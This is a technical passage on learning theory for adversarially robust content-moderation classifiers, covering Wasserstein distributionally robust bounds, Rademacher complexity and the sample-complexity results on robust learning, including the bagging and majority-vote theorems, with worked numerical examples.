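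Robust error requires a separate limit on how far each post can move, and neither adversary has one. A Wasserstein distance of higher order comes closer to imposing such a limit. The distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved and then takes the $p$-th root, so long moves count for more as $p$ increases. At $p=\infty$ only the longest move counts. Gao and colleagues show that the worst case over the ball is then found by taking the highest loss each training post can reach when moved by up to $\eta$, and averaging these losses, which is the objective of adversarial training.

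Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, work out the cases in between for squared loss. For $p$ between 2 and infinity, the worst case equals

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|w^\top x_i-y_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\eta .$$

Each example gets its own budget $t_i$, and the constraint limits how unequal these budgets can be. Order 2 with the maximum norm gives the robust form of the Lasso. Below order 2, the worst-case loss is infinite because squared loss grows faster than the constraint's measure of movement.

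The ball of order 1 can still cover evasion. If evaders move posts by $\rho$ on average and the labels stay the same, the distribution of submitted posts lies within $\rho$ of the distribution of intended posts. Therefore, if a ball of radius $\eta$ covers the distribution of intended posts, a ball of radius $\eta+\rho$ with the same centre covers the distribution of submitted posts, and the bound for linear classifiers rises by $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\|w\|_*$.

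### A gradient penalty for other losses

In a neural network the score is not linear in the post, and the exact formula no longer applies. Gao and colleagues replace the norm of the weights with the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, which measures how fast the loss changes as a post moves. If this gradient varies smoothly and the radius shrinks to zero, then for order $p>1$

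$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\eta}\mathbb E_Q[L]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(z_i)+\eta\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla L(z_i)\|_*^{q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac{p}{p-1},$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example. At order 2 the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms. At order infinity it is their plain average, which for logistic regression reproduces the approximate increase in loss from the previous section.

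The approximation error is small when $\eta$ is small. If the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance and the order is at least 2, the error is at most $H\eta^2$, so $H=10$ and $\eta=0.01$ give at most 0.001. However, networks can have much larger values of $H$, and adversarial training uses a fixed budget that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. An engineer who trains with a gradient penalty minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss, which may be lower than the true value. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst-case loss for networks from the norms of the layers' weights, but its size depends on the product of those norms.

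### How large the ball must be

The guarantee so far assumes that the ball contains $P$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use a known result on how quickly a sample approaches the distribution it is drawn from. If $P$ has light tails, meaning that extreme posts are exponentially rare, the ball contains $P$ with high probability once its radius is of order $n^{-1/d}$. Here $d$ is the dimension of the data, to which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues add one for the label.

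A million examples in 100 dimensions give $n^{-1/d}\approx0.87$, ignoring constants. To halve the radius, a platform would need about $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ times as many examples.

The rate is slow because training posts are sparse in a high-dimensional space. Turning $P$ into the training sample means moving each possible new post to some training post, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a new post to its nearest neighbour in the sample. In 100 dimensions, even a million posts leave most of the space far from any of them. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no proof can improve the rate for distributions in general, although the rate is faster in special cases, such as distributions on finitely many points.

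A radius of 0.87 makes training pointless. Take features between 0 and 1, distances in the maximum norm and a sample with equally many violating and allowed posts. All-zero weights with no offset have a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every post. For other weights, the hinge loss is at least $1-y\,h(x)$. Averaging this over the sample, where the offset cancels, shows that the penalised objective is at least

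$$1+(\eta-\|m\|_\infty)\,\|w\|_1,\qquad m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i .$$

Each entry of $m$ is at most 0.5 in size, and it reaches 0.5 only if the feature is 1 in every post with one label and 0 in every other post. So for any radius above 0.5, setting all the weights to zero is better than any other choice, and the bound on the error rate is 100%.

### Bounds that hold when the ball is too small

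The worst-case loss can exceed the true loss even if $P$ lies outside the ball. For a linear classifier, this happens whenever the penalty $\eta\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\|w\|_*$ is larger than the amount by which the average training loss underestimates the true loss. If the weights come from a bounded set, standard results give a bound on this underestimate that holds for all weights at once and shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. If the dual norm of the weights is also bounded below by a positive constant, a radius $\eta$ of the same order makes the penalty large enough. For a million examples, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001.

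Theorem 4.6 of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues carries this out. Let $\overline\Omega$ be the width of the set of weights, $\underline\Omega$ the lower limit on their dual norm and $\delta$ the failure probability. The bound holds for a radius of at least

$$\frac{2\overline\Omega}{\underline\Omega\sqrt n}\left[M d A+\sqrt{\frac{d\log\sqrt n+\log(c_3/\delta)}{c_4}}\,\right],$$

where $M$ depends on the norm and $A$, $c_3$ and $c_4$ depend on the tails of $P$. Four times as much data now roughly halves the radius in any dimension, but the dimension still affects the radius as a factor. Suppose $d=100$, $\delta=0.05$, and the ratio $\overline\Omega/\underline\Omega$ and all the other constants equal 1. The theorem then requires at least 2.56 million examples, and at that size the radius is about 0.16. The bare rate $n^{-1/2}$ would suggest 0.0006.

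The faster rate also depends on restricting the classifier's capacity, which the original claim did not require. The proof bounds the weights and uses this restriction to control sampling error for all classifiers in the class together. Only the argument with the radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ works without restricting capacity.

*On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) extends bounds that escape the curse of dimensionality to linear classifiers with Wasserstein balls of any order. Its results also cover criteria other than average loss, such as the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Reviewing later work by Wu's group, Stefansson and colleagues give a general rate of $n^{-1/(2p)}$ for order $p$, and a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ under a further condition that squared loss does not meet.

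### Exact guarantees for nonlinear classifiers

For nonlinear classifiers, earlier bounds at the faster rate included error terms that vanished only as the radius went to zero. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove a bound without these terms. They use the Wasserstein distance of order 2, with half the squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost.

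Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a class $\mathcal F$ of loss functions, one for each classifier under consideration, and makes these assumptions:

- The possible examples form a closed, bounded and convex set. The training sample consists of independent draws from $P$, and $P$ keeps some distance from the edge of the set.
- The losses are twice differentiable, with common bounds on their values and on their derivatives, which also change at a limited rate.
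- The average squared gradient under $P$ is bounded away from zero over the whole class.
- Every loss falls clearly below its maximum away from the points where it is largest, and close to those points it falls at least about as fast as a quadratic.

The theorem then supplies constants $C$ and $C'$ and a critical radius $\eta_c$ such that, for every radius in the range

$$C\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\ \le\ \eta\ \le\ \frac{\eta_c}{2}-C'\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

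the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss, for every classifier in the class at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The upper limit hardly depends on $n$, so the radius need not shrink as data accumulate. A radius well above the lower limit also covers distributions somewhat different from $P$, which matters for shifts in traffic.

The critical radius satisfies

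$$\eta_c^2=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim P}\Big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dist}\big(\xi,\arg\max f\big)^2\Big].$$

The radius $\eta_c$ measures how far the adversary has to move typical examples to reach the point where the loss is largest. Suppose we consider only violating posts, with a single feature, scam vocabulary, that runs from 0 to 1. If every post has a value of 0.8 and every classifier in the class gives the feature a positive weight, the loss is largest at 0 and $\eta_c=\sqrt{0.8^2/2}\approx0.57$. At or above this radius, the adversary can strip every post of its scam vocabulary, so the worst-case loss equals the loss at 0 and no longer depends on the data. The theorem allows radii up to about 0.28, minus the sampling term.

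Azizian and colleagues also prove a version without the fourth assumption, which is hard to check. This version requires the radius to stay below another constant that has no such simple interpretation. Both versions exclude the hinge loss, because it has a kink. Neither applies directly to classification, because two separate labels do not form a convex set. A platform could apply them to one label at a time, as in the example.

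*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes most of these restrictions. Its guarantees require a compact set of possible examples, a continuous cost and a compact class of continuous losses. These conditions cover the hinge loss, binary labels with a finite cost for changing them, and networks built from the standard piecewise-linear units. They also cover discrete data with the number of changed positions as the cost, so the adversary may substitute words in a text of fixed length.

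The proof uses the multiplier $\lambda$ from the duality formula. Sampling error changes the expected net result on each post, and dividing this error by $\lambda$ gives the equivalent reduction in the radius. Le and Malick show that below the critical radius $\lambda$ stays above some positive number $\lambda_{\rm low}$, so the reduction is at most $a/\sqrt n$ for a constant $a$. The worst-case loss around the sample at radius $\eta$ is therefore at least the worst-case loss around $P$ at radius $\eta-a/\sqrt n$, which is at least the true loss. The bound also holds at any larger radius, because enlarging the ball cannot lower the worst-case loss, but beyond the critical radius the bound can become the maximum possible loss.

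Capacity enters through the constants. Let $B$ be the largest absolute value of any loss in the class, and let $I$ be Dudley's entropy, a measure of how many distinguishable loss functions the class contains. Then

$$a=48\Big(B+\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)\Big(I+\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)+\frac{2B}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta},$$

and the sample must satisfy $n>16(a+b)^2/\rho_{\rm crit}^2$, where $b$ is a similar constant and $\rho_{\rm crit}$ is the critical radius in units of cost. For a model with $k$ parameters, $I$ grows as $\sqrt k$. Take 100 parameters, $I=10$, $\delta=0.05$, and set $B$, $\lambda_{\rm low}$ and $\rho_{\rm crit}$ to 1. The theorem then requires more than 72 million examples, and at that size a radius of about 0.14.

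Le and Malick's radius limits the average cost, so how far posts can move depends on whether the cost is distance or squared distance. A radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ lets them move by about $n^{-1/2}$ in the first case and $n^{-1/4}$ in the second. For a million examples, ignoring constants, the squared-distance rate gives 0.03, while Azizian and colleagues get 0.001 in the same units for smooth losses.

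Le and Malick also prove a limit on how pessimistic the bound can be. If the cost is distance, the losses change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and the radius is well below its critical value, then the worst-case loss exceeds the true loss by at most $K(\eta+a/\sqrt n)$.

### Robust loss as the target

An upper bound on ordinary loss is of limited use to a platform that wants to know its robust loss, the expected loss after the worst permitted alteration. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study robust loss directly. If the transport cost is zero up to a distance $\rho$ and infinite beyond it, the worst-case loss around $P$ is exactly the robust loss when each post can be altered by at most $\rho$. Their results also cover softer costs, which allow alterations larger than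 $\rho$ with a penalty that grows with the excess. They cite experiments in which training with softer costs produced more robust classifiers.

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and $B$, change at a limited rate as a post is changed, and form a class with finite entropy. Birrell and Shen prove that, if training finds the exact minimum, the robust loss of the resulting classifier exceeds the lowest in the class by at most $4D_n+t$, except with probability at most $\exp(-t^2n/2B^2)$. With $B=1$, a million examples and $t=0.003$, the bound fails with probability at most about 1%. $D_n$ measures the capacity of the class and is usually larger than $t$.

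None of these terms depends on the radius, so the bound suits adversarial training with a small, fixed budget. Some earlier bounds for this setting grew as the radius shrank, and others did not go to zero as the sample grew. Even the best classifier in the class may still have a high robust loss.

Birrell and Shen also allow the adversary to change how much each example counts, so that training concentrates on the posts the classifier handles worst. The probability that the guarantee fails then includes a term that depends on how common the rarest label is. If 0.5% of posts are violating, this term exceeds 60% for a sample of 10,000, which makes the guarantee useless. With a million examples, the term can be negligible.

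### What a platform can calculate

Most of the constants in these theorems depend on $P$. The coverage radius depends on the tails of $P$, and the critical radius is an average over $P$. Le and Malick prove that $\lambda_{\rm low}$ exists but can estimate it only for particular models. For logistic regression with posts in a ball of diameter 1 around the origin and weights whose squared length is between 1 and 10, their estimate guarantees only that $\lambda_{\rm low}$ is at least 0.0000057. With that value, $a$ is about $3\times10^{12}$, and reducing the radius to 1 would take about $10^{25}$ examples.

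In practice, engineers choose the radius by cross-validation. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues did so in their experiments, repeatedly training on four fifths of the sample and testing on the rest. Cross-validation finds a radius that performs well on similar data, but it does not establish that the radius exceeds the threshold required by any theorem. Le and Malick name efficient ways to select the radius as a priority for further research.

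Even with the right radius, a bound on hinge loss limits the error rate only loosely. Suppose the classifier mislabels 3% of training posts, and the rest lie 0.5 from the decision boundary. We scale the weights so that a distance of 0.5 gives a score of 1, which makes their dual norm 2, and set $\eta=0.05$. If the misclassified posts are also 0.5 from the boundary, each has a hinge loss of 2, and the bound is $0.06+0.10=16\%$. If they are 5 from the boundary, each has a loss of 11 and the bound rises to 43%, although the classifier makes the same number of errors.

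Theorem 5.2 of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues avoids this by bounding the error rate directly, using a linear program. With labels fixed, the adversary uses the budget to move the correctly classified posts nearest the boundary. In the example, an average movement of 0.05 can move 10% of the probability a distance of 0.5, so the worst-case error rate is 13%, however far away the misclassified posts are.

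The guarantee for this tighter bound holds only if the ball contains $P$, which requires a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. At a radius of 0.87, the adversary could move every post across the boundary, so the bound would be 100%. The theorems with faster rates do not apply, because they assume a continuous loss and the error count jumps at the boundary.

A simpler method gives a much better bound on ordinary error. If reviewers label 10,000 fresh posts drawn independently from $P$, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than about 1.2 percentage points with a probability of at most 5%. This bound has no unknown constants and holds in any dimension, for any classifier that was not trained or chosen using those posts. The same method bounds robust error only if the engineer can determine, for each post, whether some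 permitted alteration would change the decision to a wrong one.

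## Guarantees from sample size and model capacity

A check on 10,000 fresh posts works because engineers fix the classifier before they look at those posts. Training instead chooses the classifier after seeing the posts, by searching a class of classifiers for one that does well on them, and a rich enough class always contains one. For example, a program could store every permitted rewording of every violating training post, remove exactly those texts and allow everything else. Its robust training error is zero unless an allowed post shares a rewording with a violating one, yet it misses every new violating post that is not on its list. A low robust training loss therefore guarantees nothing about new posts unless the sample was large relative to the capacity of the class, meaning the variety of behaviour that its classifiers can produce.

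For a finite class of $N$ classifiers the calculation is short. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that one particular classifier has a robust error far above its robust training error. Adding up $N$ such chances gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all classifiers at once,

$$R_U(f;P)\le \widehat R_U(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A keyword filter with 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1, belongs to a class of $2^{1000}$ classifiers. With a million posts and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 1.9 percentage points. Filters with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so theorists replace $\ln N$ with other measures, mainly Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension.

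### Fitting coin flips

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels. Toss a fair coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each training post and let the class choose the member whose scores agree best with the coins:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

A single classifier has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of scores $\pm1$ on the sample has complexity 1. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply the standard bound to worst-case losses. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier in the class has a robust loss of at most

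$$\text{robust training loss}+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\text{robust losses})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Everything now depends on how much the adversary increases the middle term. For a linear score we can work this out directly. Let $D$ be the number of features, let the adversary move each feature by at most $\rho$, and let training choose among weights with $\|w\|_p\le W$. The worst permitted alteration lowers the correct-side score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ by $\rho\|w\|_1$, which is the same for every post. In the coin-flip sum this adds $-\rho\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i$. The coins add up to about $\sqrt n$ in size, and the largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $WD^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Yin and colleagues therefore obtain

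$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\ c\,\frac{\rho WD^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\ \le\ \mathfrak R_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\rho WD^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\widetilde{\mathcal F}$ contains the worst-case scores and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With 10,000 features, 10,000 posts, $W=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, limiting the Euclidean norm of the weights ($p=2$) gives an extra term of 0.1, while limiting the sum of absolute weights ($p=1$) gives 0.001, because $D^{1/q}$ is then 1. The sum of absolute weights is the dual of the adversary's maximum norm and was also the penalty used in robust training.

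The comparison makes the second limit look better than it is, because $\|w\|_1\le1$ is a much stricter condition than $\|w\|_2\le1$. If the best filter has Euclidean norm 1 and spreads its weight evenly over all 10,000 words, its absolute weights sum to 100. Any limit on that sum loose enough to allow this filter brings back the factor of $\sqrt D$. Restricting the sum of absolute weights reduces the data needed only if a few features carry most of the information.

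Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The robust generalisation gap grew with the number of features and shrank when they penalised the absolute values of the weights. They also proved that the robust complexity of neural networks whose layers have bounded spectral norms includes a factor of $\sqrt D$. These lower bounds concern the largest gap over a whole class, so a particular training method could still produce a smaller one.

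Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, reach a more cheerful conclusion, that robust linear classifiers need as many examples as ordinary ones up to a constant factor. Let $\zeta$ be the most that the adversary can move a score. Their bound on robust error is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\Big\{0,\,2-\frac{y_ih(x_i)}{\zeta}\Big\}+\frac2\zeta\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

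If posts have Euclidean norm at most 1 and the weight vector has Euclidean norm at most 3, the complexity is at most $3/\sqrt n$. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of 0.2 can move a score by at most 0.6, and with a million posts the last two terms add up to about 1.1 percentage points, however many features there are. If the adversary's budget is in the maximum norm, the number of features matters again, but through the training loss rather than the complexity term. In that case $\zeta$ can be as large as $\rho W\sqrt D$, and a training post has zero loss only if its score is at least $2\zeta$ on the correct side.

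### Which penalty narrows the gap

The same reasoning can help in choosing a penalty. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, bound the robust complexity of linear classifiers by an ordinary term plus $\rho/(2\sqrt n)$ times the largest dual norm the penalty permits. The second term grows with the perturbation budget $\rho$, so a penalty that controls the dual norm should matter more against stronger adversaries.

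They test this with exact calculations, assuming that features are independent and normally distributed, that a noisy linear rule produces the labels, and that the number of posts and the number of features grow in a fixed ratio. Against an adversary limited in the maximum norm, penalising absolute weights beats penalising squared weights when the budget is large and posts are few relative to features. The advantage comes from posts that the classifier labels correctly until someone alters them. With as many posts as features, the best exponent for the penalty falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows.

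Their results also cover adversaries who can change some features more easily than others. Suppose the budget limits $\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j\delta_j^2}$, where $\delta_j$ is the change in feature $j$, and the penalty is $\sum_j\alpha_jw_j^2$. The extra term is then proportional to the largest value of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_j\alpha_j}$, which favours setting $\alpha_j=1/\lambda_j$. Scammers can respell a word very easily but need the payment link, so an engineer following this rule would penalise weights on spellings heavily and the weight on the link lightly.

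### A distribution on which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, for one simple distribution, every possible learning method needs more examples for robust learning than for standard learning. A loose bound therefore cannot explain the extra term for robust learning in that case.

In their model, a fair coin decides the label $y$, and the post is $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$. The unknown vector $\theta$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt D$, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise in each feature is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $D^{1/4}$. With 10,000 features, ignoring constants, the noise in each feature is ten times the signal, so a classifier must sum evidence over many features to recover the label.

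One labelled post $(x,y)$ is enough for an ordinary error of 1% if $\sigma^2$ is a small enough multiple of $\sqrt D$. The classifier takes $w=yx$ as its weights, which equal $\theta$ plus noise. On a new post, the signal contributes about $D$ to the score and the noise about $\sigma^2\sqrt D$, so the limit on $\sigma^2$ keeps the noise smaller than the signal.

An adversary with budget $\rho$ per feature can lower the score by $\rho\|w\|_1$. With one post, each weight is mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the reduction is about $0.8\rho\sigma D$, which exceeds the signal once $\rho$ is somewhat above $1/\sigma$. Averaging $yx$ over $n$ posts shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack then fails once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $\rho^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\rho^2\sqrt D$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many posts suffice for budgets up to 0.25. Ignoring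 constants, a million features and a budget of 0.25 require about 60 posts instead of one.

They also prove that with fewer than about $\rho^2\sqrt D/\log D$ posts, any learning method has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1-1/D)$, hardly better than tossing a coin. In the proof, they draw $\theta$ at random. Given the training sample, a new violating post then has a normal distribution centred at some point $\bar z$, and a new allowed post has the same distribution centred at $-\bar z$. If the sample is small, probably no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\rho$ in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract $\bar z$ from violating posts and add it to allowed ones, which gives both kinds the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them.

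A second model shows how much this depends on the distribution. In this model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees slightly more often than not with the label's pattern. One post is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt D$ posts to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single post. Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed on images of digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on colour photographs. Rounding would not help a keyword filter much either, because an evader who deletes a word changes its feature completely, from present to absent.

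### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether comparable results hold for a given class of classifiers under every distribution, which is the usual setting of learning theory. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, $d$. If $d$ is finite, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works for every distribution and needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. A linear filter with 999 keywords and an offset has $d=1{,}000$.

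Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that the robust version of this rule can fail even at $d=1$. Applied to moderation, their construction starts with 300 violating posts whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each choice of 100 of these posts, the class contains one classifier that removes everything except one rewording of each chosen post. No two classifiers miss the same rewording.

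This class has VC dimension 1. To label two texts in every possible way, one classifier would have to allow both, and another would have to allow the first and remove the second. The first text would then be a blind spot of both classifiers, but no two classifiers in this construction share a blind spot. The patterns of robust errors are far more varied, because for any choice of 100 of the 300 posts, some classifier fails on those 100.

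Now let the live distribution be uniform over 200 of the posts, chosen so that one classifier has all its blind spots among the other 100. That classifier has a robust error of zero. A learner sees 100 training posts, all violating, and must pick a classifier from the class. It can avoid blind spots in the posts it has seen, but at least 200 posts remain unseen. Blind spots are harmless on only the 100 posts outside the live distribution, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which those are. On average, at least 50 of its classifier's 100 blind spots fall on live posts, for an average robust error of at least 25%. By combining such classes for every sample size, Montasser and colleagues obtain a single class of VC dimension at most 1 on which no amount of data is enough for such a learner.

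The failure affects proper learners, which must output a member of the class. An improper learner may output a classifier outside the class. In this example, it could output the program that removes everything, which makes no robust errors. A majority vote of any three different members also makes none, since no two members share a blind spot.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner exists for every class of finite VC dimension $d$ and every perturbation set. Their method used boosting, which trains classifiers in sequence, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needed grew with $d\,d^*$. The dual VC dimension $d^*$ is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class for which every possible combination of decisions occurs on some text. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for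 $d=10$. With $n$ training posts, the method also needed on the order of $n^d$ runs of the robust empirical risk minimiser, the rule that picks the classifier with the fewest robust training errors. For 1,000 posts and $d=10$, that is on the order of $10^{30}$ runs.

### Bagging

Two papers removed the exponential number of examples in 2026. In August, Montasser proved that bagging is enough. Bagging is a method from the 1990s that trains a classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser's version draws a length $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, samples $t$ posts with replacement from the first $t$, and runs the robust minimiser on them. It repeats this on the order of $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ times. If some classifier in the class has a robust error of zero, the vote has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a robust error of order

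$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The majority vote works because one rewording has to fool half of the classifiers at once. An adversary facing a single classifier can tailor the rewording to its weaknesses, but an adversary facing the vote must use the same rewording of a post against every classifier. Once we fix a rule that assigns a rewording to each post, errors on the reworded posts are ordinary errors of a class with VC dimension at most $d$, and classical theory applies. Let $a(x,y)$ be the largest share of robust minimisers, each trained on its own random sample, that a single rewording of $x$ can fool. Montasser shows that the average of $a(x,y)^2$ is at most a constant times $d/n$. The majority vote can fail only on posts where this share is at least one half, so such posts must be rare.

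In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate with a different resampling scheme. They keep each training post with probability one half, run the robust minimiser on what remains and take a vote over all $2^n$ possible subsets. They also cover the case in which every classifier in the class makes some robust errors. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class, a version of the method that learns its voting threshold from held-out posts satisfies

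$$R_U(\hat h;P)\le R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is the same for every problem. Take $d=1{,}000$ and a million posts, set $C$ to 1 and ignore the term in $\delta$. If the best classifier has a robust error of 1%, the bound is 1.4%. If the best has 20%, the bound is 21.5%.

For every perturbation set, these rates match those of ordinary learning up to constant factors. No better rates are possible in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary cannot change the input.

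Some platforms would prefer to run one classifier instead of a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this is possible when the class always contains a member that agrees with the majority on every input where fewer than $1/k$ of the voters dissent. The number of examples needed then grows with $k\,d\log k$.

### Why at most 60d mistakes are possible

The core of Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument is an elementary counting proof. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no robust error on $n$ training posts. For each subset $A$ of the posts, let $h_A$ be the classifier that the robust minimiser returns for $A$. Since zero robust errors are achievable, $h_A$ correctly labels every permitted rewording of every post in $A$.

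For each post $i$, take the vote of all the classifiers trained without it, and test that vote on every permitted rewording of the post. Let $q$ be the number of posts for which the vote is wrong on at least one rewording, and for each of these posts fix one such rewording $z_i$. We claim that $q\le60d$, however large $n$ is.

The first half of the proof shows that many subsets make many errors. If post $i$ fails, at least half of the $2^{n-1}$ subsets without it produce a classifier that is wrong on $z_i$. That is at least a quarter of all $2^n$ subsets. Averaged over all subsets, $h_A$ is therefore wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ rewordings. Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least $q/5$ of them. No classifier is wrong on more than $q$, so

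$$\frac q4\le g\,q+(1-g)\frac q5,$$

which gives $g\ge1/16$.

The second half shows that subsets with many errors are rare. The errors of $h_A$ on the $q$ rewordings form a pattern of zeros and ones. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result on the VC dimension, a class of dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns when $q\ge d$. At least $2^n/16$ subsets have patterns with $q/5$ or more errors, so some single pattern of this kind comes from at least

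$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

subsets. But $h_A$ can be wrong on $z_i$ only if $A$ omits post $i$. All the subsets behind this pattern therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more posts, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d .$$

At $q=60d$ the left side is $4096^d$ and the right side is about $16\times163^d$, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger $q$, because the left side grows faster.

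To turn this into an error rate, we draw $n+1$ posts from $P$ and leave one out at random. The other $n$ are an ordinary training sample and the one left out is a new post, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most $60d/(n+1)$. For $d=1{,}000$ and a target of 1%, the proof requires 6 million labelled posts. The factor of 60 has to be large enough for $d=1$ too. At $d=1{,}000$ the inequality already fails at $q=33d$, which lowers the requirement to about 3.3 million.

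If only 0.5% of posts violate policy, guaranteeing that the vote misses at most a tenth of them requires an overall robust error of at most 0.05%. With the factor of 60, guaranteeing that error rate requires 120 million posts.

These figures bound the average over training samples. To get a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Hanneke and Shaeiri compute a vote from the first $t$ posts for every $t$ from $n/4$ to $n-1$ and take a majority of these votes. The final majority fails only where at least half of the votes fail, so its robust error is at most twice their average. The proof does not specify the constant in this high-probability bound.

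### Two meanings of extra cost

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed, while Schmidt and colleagues proved that it can multiply that number by $\sqrt D$. Both are right because they compare different quantities. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider the number of examples that suffices for the worst distribution, which for linear classifiers is proportional to $D$ with or without an adversary. Schmidt and colleagues consider one distribution that is unusually easy for ordinary learning, where robustness raises the requirement from one example to about $\sqrt D$, still far below the worst case.

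Bagging cannot avoid the increase, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning method, including improper ones. A platform also trains on one distribution, which is probably not the worst case. The 2026 theorems therefore do not show that enough data for good ordinary accuracy will also make a classifier robust. When Schmidt and colleagues experimented on a collection of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

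### What the bagging theorems assume

The learner must know the perturbation set, but the bounds do not depend on the set's size. A platform that moves from one-word edits to all paraphrases therefore does not need more posts to reach the same excess error over $R^*$. However, $R^*$ itself rises, because fewer classifiers, or none, correctly label every paraphrase of most posts.

The step from leave-one-out mistakes to mistakes on new posts requires the posts to be independent draws from $P$. If a spam campaign supplies a thousand copies of one message, leaving out one copy keeps 999 in the sample. Almost every subset then contains the message, so the vote passes the test on all thousand copies without providing any evidence about the next campaign.

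The minimiser must also be exact, because the counting proof relies on $h_A$ never being wrong on a permitted rewording of a post in $A$. Adversarial training only approximates such a minimiser, so a real network can be wrong on rewordings of posts it trained on, and the second half of the proof no longer holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote over imperfectly trained classifiers reduces robust overfitting in practice.

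### The cost of computing a robust classifier

A vote over $2^n$ subsets is impossible to compute, but voting over a random selection of them is enough. The methods in both papers require on the order of $d^*$ runs of the minimiser, plus logarithmic terms, which can be done in parallel. For linear classifiers $d^*$ equals $d$, so with $d=1{,}000$ the platform would train on the order of a thousand classifiers.

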